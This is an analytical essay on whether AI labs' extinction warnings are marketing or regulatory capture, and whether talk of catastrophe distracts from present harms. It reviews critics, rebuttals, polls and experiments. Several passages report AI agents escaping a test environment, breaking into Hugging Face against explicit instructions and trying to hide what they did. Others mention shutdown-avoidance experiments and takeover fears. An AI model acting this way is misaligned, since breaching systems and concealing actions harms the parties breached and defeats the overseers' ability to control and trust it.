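David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar accusation in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

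Regulatory capture can benefit a company even when the rules cost it money. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer £10 million a year. A company with £5 billion in revenue would lose 0.2% of that, while a start-up with £20 million would lose half. The start-up may well close, and the big company can take its customers. A law that bound only the largest developers would reverse the advantage, so the details of the rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives than whether it favours regulation.

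Sacks and the left-wing critics agree about little else. Sacks thinks fear of AI leads to too much regulation. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert quoted in Prospect, thinks rules written for "a future fantasy" would leave the industry's present power alone. Fear could do both, by producing heavy rules in some areas and none in others, but critics who use the word "capture" ought to say which rules would be different without the warnings.

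### September 2026

OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own models within about a week, according to the Associated Press, and both companies paused some of their tests.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher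 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. O'Connell (2026) wrote in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that Amodei publicly agreed with the estimate of about 10%.

Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". There was some organisation behind it. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said that he made the decision alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and researchers at non-profits quickly spread his posts. Some of those non-profits have funders with links to effective altruism. This is good evidence that campaigners wanted people to read the posts, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic arranged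 for somebody to call it irresponsible two months before it sold shares to the public.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, two short of the six he needed to keep any of his shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity* reports that he told the news site Axios he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. But he still held shares in OpenAI. In November he called them "blood money" while saying that he liked money. After people mocked him for this, he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). So he did have a financial stake in the industry when he posted, although accusing OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives would be an unlikely way to raise its share price.

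### Seymour against Phillips

The British writer Richard Seymour argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin on 16 September that predictions of extinction are an aggressive sales pitch. The next day the magazine published Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which argued that unions and governments should confront the dangers of AI instead of dismissing them as hype.

In an earlier post on X, which Phillips quotes, Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game, but in his article he says he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. If the researchers are sincere, their warnings are marketing only in their effect, just as an honest customer's praise can be good advertising.

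His account of that effect is the most convincing part of the article. He asks why anyone would keep building something with a 10% chance of killing everybody, and answers that "the risk is the justification". If the technology is coming anyway and could be deadly, then the most conscientious people should build it first, and they will need a lot of money. Seymour notes that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to Google's DeepMind. Coxon describes Anthropic in almost the same way in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He says that its staff understand the danger but feel they must win the race before someone less careful does, which he calls a "hubristic gamble". A person can therefore accept Seymour's whole account of how the industry uses the risk and still think the risk is real.

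Seymour's case that the risk of extinction is not real depends mainly on what a language model is. He writes in Jacobin that a model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed mathematical function that runs whenever somebody uses it, has no inner life, and keeps nothing between uses. In his view, the goals researchers speak of are at best a convenient description of the model's regular behavior. He says the argument for catastrophe treats this description as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

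But a system can act as if it had a further goal without wanting anything. A chess program has no desire to win and no inner life, yet it protects its queen. Nobody has to give it that goal, because it searches for moves that lead to winning positions and finds fewer such moves once the queen is gone. An AI system that chooses actions by their likely results could avoid being switched off for the same reason. It could also persist with a long task even though the underlying function never changes, because developers can save an agent's notes and feed them back to the model at each step. Seymour is right that somebody still has to show that real models choose actions this way over long periods. The shutdown experiments are some evidence that they do, but they are not conclusive.

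The two writers also read the Hugging Face incident differently. According to a summary of his article in the Italian magazine Internazionale, Seymour points out that OpenAI had connected its models to tools and relaxed their safety restrictions for the test, so he thinks the programs did what their makers had set them up to do. Phillips stresses that the agents went onto the internet against explicit instructions and tried to hide what they had done. Both descriptions could be accurate, since OpenAI created the conditions and the agents then disobeyed its instructions. That disobedience is worrying whether or not anyone calls it a rebellion.

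The Contrarian makes Seymour's point more sharply, using the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which people pass blame along until nobody has it. It argues that OpenAI made the break-in sound like nobody's fault by talking about a mysterious creature rather than a weapon it had made and used to commit a crime. This is a fair complaint about how companies talk, but a company can still be responsible for agents that are dangerous and act on their own. If a dog bites a neighbour, the owner is in trouble because the dog can act on its own and the owner failed to control it.

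Phillips grants that people have good reasons to be sceptical. Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse, and earlier predictions of disaster came to nothing, including the fear that a particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. But past false alarms don't rule out a real danger, and Phillips thinks the lesson is to look at the evidence each time. Seymour complained on X that technologists had been making such warnings for over a decade. That would be a strong objection if they had predicted extinction by 2020. But Bostrom's 2014 book was about what might happen once superintelligence existed, so the years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether he was right.

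Seymour's last argument is that unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation from harms such as fraud, the use of automation to hold down wages, and the water and energy that data centres consume. If the threats have some foundation, however, opposing them is also a sensible use of people's time, and the dispute is about how to divide that time.

### Whether the companies exaggerate what AI can do

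The marketing argument usually comes with the claim that AI is much weaker than it looks, because a warning is hype only if it exaggerates. According to Internazionale, Seymour's example is OpenAI's announcement that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. He objected that OpenAI had built on the work of the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, that nobody had peer-reviewed the result, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved.

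The proof is correct. It is written in a form that a computer can check line by line, which is a stricter test than peer review, and it shows that a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. The dispute is over credit. If Seymour is right that OpenAI started from the two mathematicians' results, OpenAI deserves less credit, but its agents still produced the proof.

"Elaborate autocomplete" fairly describes how developers begin to train a language model, by making it predict the next piece of a text, but this training puts no obvious limit on what the model can do afterwards. The Navier–Stokes proof removes one of Seymour's reasons for thinking Coxon wrong. It does not show that Coxon is right, because models still make things up and being good at mathematics falls far short of being able to overthrow a government.

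Companies do exaggerate in other areas. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* describes firms that claimed to have replaced workers with AI, then quietly rehired them or brought in gig workers. It argues that employers can push down pay with the threat of replacement alone. In this case, a false belief about AI's power does real damage. But critics who rely on AI being weak have a weaker argument each time it improves. Blix, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, offers other critics on the left a way to avoid this. Calling something hype is a claim about what the technology can do, and he thinks the real problem is the political projects that AI serves, which would hardly change if the hype disappeared.

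### What marketing would look like

The fear of AI is much older than the products it supposedly helps to sell, which is evidence against the theory that companies invented it. In 1951, Alan Turing already expected machines to take control, and O'Connell heard the same warnings a decade ago, when most people still thought of AI as science fiction. O'Connell didn't believe them then and still has mixed feelings, so this account does not come from a convert. The theory could still be true in a subtler form, in which companies took over an existing fear because it was useful. Seymour describes something like this when quoting Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, as saying that climate change was bad but that AI could make humanity extinct.

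If the warnings were marketing, they should also be stronger in public than in private. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers instead soften their words for the press while admitting their fear to colleagues. Readers have only his word for this, but Kevin Roose, a journalist who first visited Anthropic in 2023, recorded something similar at the time. On NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), Roose read from his notes on that visit, which describe Anthropic as the most worried company he had ever covered and say that there was "nothing fake or cynical" about it. He also wrote that he did not know why anyone would invest in such a company. Roose's co-host, Casey Newton, says on the programme that he is engaged to somebody who works at Anthropic, but Roose's notes are from years before the company was worth a fortune.

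OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in itself and called it a "warning shot", which is the sceptic's best evidence on disclosure. Later revelations fit the marketing theory less well. The Nation reports that outside investigators uncovered many of the other break-ins, that OpenAI had to acknowledge one after Reuters reported it, and that OpenAI described its agents' behaviour in another as "benign". A company that wanted to advertise how dangerous its agents were would presumably disclose the break-ins before reporters found them, and would not play down the danger afterwards.

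### What the companies ask governments for

*AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic has spent money lobbying for more government control of AI. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (Big Technology, 2025) reports that he also called for limits on selling advanced chips to China, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rebuked him for it.

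A company that used fear only to attract investors would have had no reason to oppose the moratorium, since it could have kept making frightening speeches during ten years without new rules. Opposing the moratorium is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the marketing theory, though a company that hoped to shape the rules would oppose it too. The limits on chips are even weaker evidence, because they would hold back Chinese developers who might be careless but who also compete with Anthropic.

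After Coxon resigned, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman broadly agreed. Sacks replied that nobody was stopping them. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) discusses a post in which Sacks argued that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down and said he suspected another attempt at regulatory capture. Sacks also told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run an AI company if he thought AI would end humanity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

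The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone will be overtaken. Sacks seems to accept this reasoning about countries, since he told CBS that China would race ahead if America paused. But he has a point about the proposals. According to The Nation, most of what Amodei suggested was voluntary and he was vague about government regulation, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were reportedly discussing a standards body of their own. A joint slowdown might even benefit the companies, because it would save them billions in training costs, and The Contrarian suspects that it would give some of them time to improve their profits before selling shares. This is the evidence about motive that best fits the theory of regulatory capture.

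### Whether fear brings in money

A speech warning of extinction suggests to investors that AI is powerful, but also that a government might ban it. Suppose an investor values an AI company at £100 billion. After the speech, she thinks the technology is worth 20% more, but also that there is a one in five chance of a ban that would make the company worthless. She now values the company at £120 billion × 0.8, or £96 billion. The speech would have raised her valuation only if she had put the chance of a ban below one in six.

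The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year, mainly because of worries about safety, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026). The Israeli newspaper could not tell whether Coxon had caused the delay or OpenAI had planned it anyway. Anthropic went ahead in November with the largest share sale in history, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which fell to $1.3 trillion by the end of the first day. In September, The Nation had mentioned an expected valuation of $2 trillion. Many things besides fear could explain the difference, but investors clearly had not rushed to buy or to sell.

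Anthropic's valuation over a longer period gives little support to the idea that fear attracts investors. The valuation was $61 billion in the summer of 2025, according to Big Technology, and it had risen about 25-fold by the time of the share sale. Anthropic's leaders gave roughly the same warnings throughout, while its business grew. Its annualized revenue more than tripled between March and July 2025 alone, from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion.

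The writer Cory Doctorow has a simpler explanation of why people invest in AI. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says that AI companies promise a machine that can do a worker's job, so that the employer can keep half of the worker's salary and pay the other half to the AI company. That promise would attract investors even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. His explanation also fits Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025), which describes hype as a structural part of an economy that depends on venture capital, where investors fund companies that promise growth.

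The warnings have been bad marketing with the public. The Nation cites a Pew poll in which the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Smith compares the industry to a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave that cooks dinner perfectly, leaves the family unable to work and has a small chance of killing everyone on Earth.

### What people with nothing to sell think

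The argument about motives is weakest against people who don't work for AI companies. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", according to Prospect. Smith discusses a 2023 survey of 800 published AI researchers, about a third of whom put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Some of them presumably work in the industry, and knowing how to build a model does not make someone good at forecasting. Still, marketing by two or three companies would not explain why so many researchers give such estimates.

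Phillips also cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned that AI could threaten the systems banks depend on, and the British government's AI Security Institute, which has moved from ethical questions towards cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Phillips argues that AI could be far more dangerous than people who talk of criti-hype admit, and both examples can support that argument whether or not Bailey or the institute believes AI could cause extinction.

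Independent experts are also divided. Bender works at a university and Timnit Gebru runs her own research institute, and both consider much of the talk about catastrophe science fiction. When somebody on X asked Gebru to respond to an account of the Hugging Face incident, she said she had not spent decades in research to explain that the Cookie Monster isn't real. The Contrarian doubts that the outsiders who investigated the incident were neutral, because some of them already believed that AI would soon transform the world. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the break-in felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A reader who discounts Cotra's interpretation for this reason can still check what the agents did, because they left tens of thousands of messages.

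### A warning can be profitable and true

Companies that sell smoke alarms make more money when people are afraid of fire, but it would be a genetic fallacy to conclude from this that houses don't burn down. Seymour mostly avoids this mistake, because he gives separate reasons for thinking that AI has no goals and that companies overstate its abilities. Those reasons have some weaknesses, but they are about AI itself, so their strength doesn't depend on whether Anthropic makes a profit.

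People who believe the warnings can make the opposite mistake of treating sincerity as proof. Roose's notes show that Anthropic's staff were frightened in 2023, but frightened people are often wrong. Smith thinks the founders' fears are genuine partly because Amodei and Musk, who are more worried than Altman, have also pushed harder for a pause. That is a reasonable way to judge their sincerity, but having people with no shares in the company run tests and publish the results would be more useful for finding out whether the founders are right.

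## Whether talk of catastrophe draws public concern away from present harms

In its proper sense, the distraction claim is that warnings of catastrophe can do damage by making people forget about more urgent problems, even if the warnings are sincere and true. Because the claim is about people's attention, researchers can test it without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

### The claim in 2023 and in 2026

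In May 2023, just after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker said that such fears were "distracting us from what's real on the ground" (Fast Company, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*). She said they distracted particularly from the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves.

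Whittaker, who had also worked at Google, organised employees against a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She says the company forced her out in 2019 (Google says she chose to leave), and she didn't remember Hinton supporting the protests. Hinton had said on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, and Whittaker answered that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them. Hinton's remark is a good example of what the critics complain about, but one scientist's ranking of two dangers is not evidence about public concern.

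At a Berlin conference that June, Whittaker said there was no evidence that AI was close to malevolent superintelligence "or ever will be", according to Meyer's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023). If she is right, any attention people give to superintelligence is wasted. The 2023 *Nature* editorial was almost as dismissive. It compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply by the philosopher Huw Price.

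Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the surer people need to be that it won't happen before they ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is over a million times higher. The comparison is loose, since one figure is per flight and the other per decade, and Hubinger may be badly wrong. But his estimate would have to be too high by an enormous factor for people to be able to ignore the risk under Price's rule. This is a good answer to *Nature*'s demand that people stop talking about doomsday. It doesn't show that the talk takes nothing away from other problems, and Price accepts that time and money are limited.

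Critics in 2026 tend to concede more. Jeet Heer writes in The Nation that nobody can completely dismiss AI researchers' fears as fearmongering, but he complains that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its users, as in Gaza. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic similarly thinks it reasonable to worry about rogue agents and superintelligence, but says that people are so fixated on them that "we're forgetting AI is already causing real harm".

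Marcetic first describes an incident from the spring of 2026, reported by CNN, in which an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials realised the report was nonsense. Marcetic also describes students who no longer learn to think because AI writes their essays, and an attack that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls after American officers trusted an AI tool called Maven to catch errors in their choice of targets.

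The Chinese ship is an odd example of a harm that fear of catastrophe hides. Marcetic points out that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear, so the incident was a near miss with an accidental catastrophe. People who worry about catastrophic risk have every reason to want it widely reported. His objection makes more sense if it is only about superintelligence, which he thinks gets too much attention compared with stupid machines that people trust too much.

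A critic can take superintelligence seriously and still want people to spend less time on it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued in 2025 that policymakers must understand the existential threat, but that they and AI researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks while resources are scarce. This argument is harder to dismiss than Whittaker's because it would still hold if the danger turned out to be real.

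### The argument as two premises

Swoboda and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives more influence to executives who want to regulate themselves, and leads companies to talk about future risks and politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today.

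If both premises are true, talk of catastrophe does distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives have also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the risks. Companies also discuss present harms when their reputation is at stake. In 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased output of the company's image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline.

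They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger does not always reduce attention to another. They call the claims behind the argument "largely unsupported". They accept that some distraction could occur, for instance if a company talked only about AI systems that don't exist yet and explicitly played down current harms.

Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which would prefer this verdict. The reasoning also has a gap, because the critics' argument doesn't require all four effects. If companies' talk about the future is enough to distract people, the argument holds even if investment has nothing to do with it. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the effects one at a time, but mostly by offering a more likely explanation or a counterexample. They don't measure how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

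### When one worry crowds out another

Suppose A is all the attention people give to AI, and x is the share that goes to catastrophe. The rest, A(1 − x), goes to present harms. If A is 100 and x is 5%, present harms get 95.

Now suppose frightening news raises the share for catastrophe to 30%. If total attention, A, stays at 100, attention to present harms falls from 95 to 70, and the critics are right. But frightening news may also make more people interested in AI. If A grows to 180, present harms get 126, more than before despite their smaller share. Present harms gain attention only if A rises above 95 ÷ 0.7, or about 136, an increase of about 36%.

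A critic who finds that a growing share of headlines are about extinction has therefore not shown that anything was crowded out. Growth in attention to present harms doesn't settle the question either, because that attention might have grown faster without the talk of catastrophe. Suppose total attention, A, would have risen to 150 anyway as people began to use AI at work, and catastrophe's share, x, would have stayed at 5%. Present harms would then have got 142.5. They actually get 126, so the talk has reduced attention to them by 16.5, even though they get more than they used to. If A would have reached only 110 without the talk, present harms would have got 104.5, and the talk has increased attention to them by 21.5.

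The formula also assumes that every minute of attention goes to one subject or the other. But someone who reads about the Chinese ship learns about a present failure and a possible catastrophe at the same time. The two concerns have less need to compete for attention when more stories cover both.

### Acemoglu and Alexander

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the distraction claim in The Washington Post in 2021. He wrote that people should stop worrying about evil superintelligence and be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". According to MIT News, he argued that AI was already affecting jobs, criminal justice and democratic debate, and called for oversight.

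Scott Alexander replied that July in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, which quotes these lines. He mainly objects that Acemoglu's article lists the harms AI does now and then concludes that superintelligence is nothing to worry about, without making any argument about superintelligence. The same reasoning would imply that climate change can't cause famines in 2100 because it is already contributing to wildfires.

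Alexander also thought Acemoglu's evidence of present harm was thin. One of the papers Acemoglu cited, and had co-written, found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but found no detectable effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander admits that he tends to "put down" research on the risks of existing AI, and calls himself a hypocrite for it. So the critics are right that some people who worry about superintelligence are dismissive of present harms, although Alexander stresses that he doesn't speak for the rest.

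Some readers offered a better version of Acemoglu's argument, in which the public has only so much interest in AI, so interest in superintelligence leaves less for unemployment and autonomous weapons. Alexander answered in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* by inventing similar arguments on other subjects, such as that people should worry about the police faking evidence instead of police brutality, or about the smaller wars going on now instead of nuclear war. He had never heard anybody make such arguments, and he tried to work out why.

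Alexander answers with two terms from economics. Two goods are complements if having more of one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. Police brutality and faked evidence are complements, because a person who hears about either becomes more suspicious of the police. Unrelated subjects, such as obstruction in Congress and new variants of COVID, hardly affect each other. The distraction claim requires present and future dangers from AI to be substitutes, similar enough to compete for concern but too different to reinforce it. Alexander jokingly suggests that no other pair of topics works this way.

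People who call AI risk a distraction aren't quite the only ones who argue this way. Politicians who want to cut foreign aid often say that the money should go to poor people at home. Alexander remembers an article which argued that money for research into curing disabilities should go to supporting disabled people instead. Both examples are about money, and he grants that the argument makes more sense when one organisation controls a budget. His comparisons show that the distraction claim is unusual, but they can't show that it is false, because people might react differently to news about AI than to news about the police.

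Acemoglu has since changed his mind about one of his premises. In 2021 he wrote that AI was not capable of anything close to true reasoning. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that people would need to have their "head in the sand" to think AI is a stochastic parrot, meaning a program that strings together bits of text it has seen. He complained that parts of the left refuse to hear any argument that AI has capabilities, and said it had become "sort of radical" to hold two apparently conflicting ideas at once. The two ideas were welcoming scientific advances and fearing job losses, so he was not withdrawing the distraction claim.

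### What people thought after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim directly in 2024. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with the opening lines of the stories, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

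Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question combined two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

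The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The next table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms, where a decrease would be a sign of distraction.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
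|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these numbers could easily be due to chance. Researchers usually take a result seriously if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so by that standard they could expect three or four false alarms. They therefore used a stricter test that accounts for the number of hypotheses. Of the changes in the table, only the +0.18 in the first experiment passes this test, and distraction would have produced a decrease.

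The −0.42 result narrowly misses statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Critics can fairly cite it as a sign of distraction, because people who had just read about the end of humanity thought that present harms would matter less. But Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to see whether their earlier results would hold up, and this one didn't. The third experiment's estimate of +0.11 is itself uncertain. The range calculated from the published statistics runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

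In Alexander's terms, the two worries look roughly independent, or perhaps weakly complementary. The experiments provide little evidence that they are substitutes.

Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was much more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even if they had read about extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as greater concern about present harms. That slightly overstates the ratings, because someone can be certain that AI will spread misinformation and still worry more about a small chance of extinction.

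Months of alarming news might have a different effect from a few minutes spent reading five headlines. The ratings also measure beliefs rather than actions. Some participants had the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

A bigger limitation is that the control group read no headlines at all, so the stories about extinction didn't replace stories about discrimination, as they might on a real front page. The experiments are good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't displace a reader's other worries, but they can't show whether newspapers cover other harms less when they cover extinction. Comparing the people who read about extinction with those who read about present harms would come closer to testing that.

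In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the suitably modest claim that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Later research hasn't filled these gaps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studied a much longer exposure, a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about existential risk, and the results don't cover their views on present harms. In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still described the distraction question as contested. Among the critics, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential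 plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. That could happen even if ordinary readers worry about discrimination as much as before.

### Which warnings move people

Campaigners have found that warning of extinction is a poor way to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

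The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and write as advocates who want the public to demand regulation. They think the danger of extinction is real, and they hope campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release, that also make a catastrophe less likely.

Their result suggests that campaigners should talk about present harms instead, but it doesn't establish the distraction claim. The test shows only which message people prefer when they have to choose, and people can prefer one message without the other weakening its effect. The scores are also relative, so they could stay the same even if every message became twice as moving. They can't show whether hearing about extinction makes anybody care less about jobs.

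A campaign can still lose support by choosing the wrong message. Suppose it can afford 10,000 leaflets, and that one reader in 50 will sign a petition after a leaflet about jobs, but only one in 200 after a leaflet about extinction. The campaign would get 200 signatures with the jobs leaflet and 50 with the extinction leaflet, even if the extinction leaflet made nobody less worried about work. So critics who tell campaigners to talk about present harms may be giving good advice, even if they are wrong that talk of extinction reduces concern about those harms.

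The result counts slightly against the distraction claim, because a subject that bores people can't take up much of their attention. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low throughout, even around major events such as the international AI safety summit of November 2023. In August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide linked to a chatbot, searches for "AI suicide" jumped, searches for "AI regulation" rose, and searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly. That looks more like one worry increasing another than like competition, although searches are a crude and volatile measure of what people care about. The data also stop a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and polls since then have found that fear of extinction is common in the United States.

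A larger British trial had a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that in March 2026 the Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. The post adds that PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning about extinction from AI, drew only about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London that February.

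Campaigners may not have to choose between present harms and catastrophe, however. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, using dial tests, in which people typically turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety rules appealed to men and women of both ideologies. It began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face break-in, and then turned to catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and these tested support for rules rather than how much people worry. But if the two subjects competed for people's concern, it would be surprising for an argument that moves from one to the other to appeal so widely.

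## Whether laws, money and research have shifted away from present harms

Governments and foundations have to divide their budgets, so they could neglect present harms even if the public worries about them as much as ever. In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, complained that people kept asserting or denying, without looking at any evidence, that warnings of extinction caused such neglect. He examined five kinds of evidence and disclosed that his own work was closer to the side that worries about catastrophe.

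He started with policy. The warnings became prominent in the spring of 2023, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which it should have neglected if the warnings had pushed those worries aside. Joy Buolamwini, who thinks talk of extinction diverts money and lawmakers' attention from existing harms, called the order "quite comprehensive".

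Britain's AI Safety Summit that November was less reassuring, since three of its four round tables on risk covered topics related to existential risk. Myers West and Kak, of the AI Now Institute, objected in The Atlantic that algorithms had already wrongly denied some people health cover and kept others in custody. The organisers had said in advance that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation. Grunewald found this reasonable, because environmental summits also tend to discuss climate change rather than litter. But the organisers' answer is good only if someone does deal with bias through those processes.

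Grunewald then used Google data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. Most effects were too small to tell apart from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. He called this weak evidence, because other events could have affected both. He also found that critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers at least as fast after the warnings began as before, though some of those followers may have come for their arguments about extinction rather than discrimination.

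Funders were also still supporting work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year as its previous grant. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so Grunewald could rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline.

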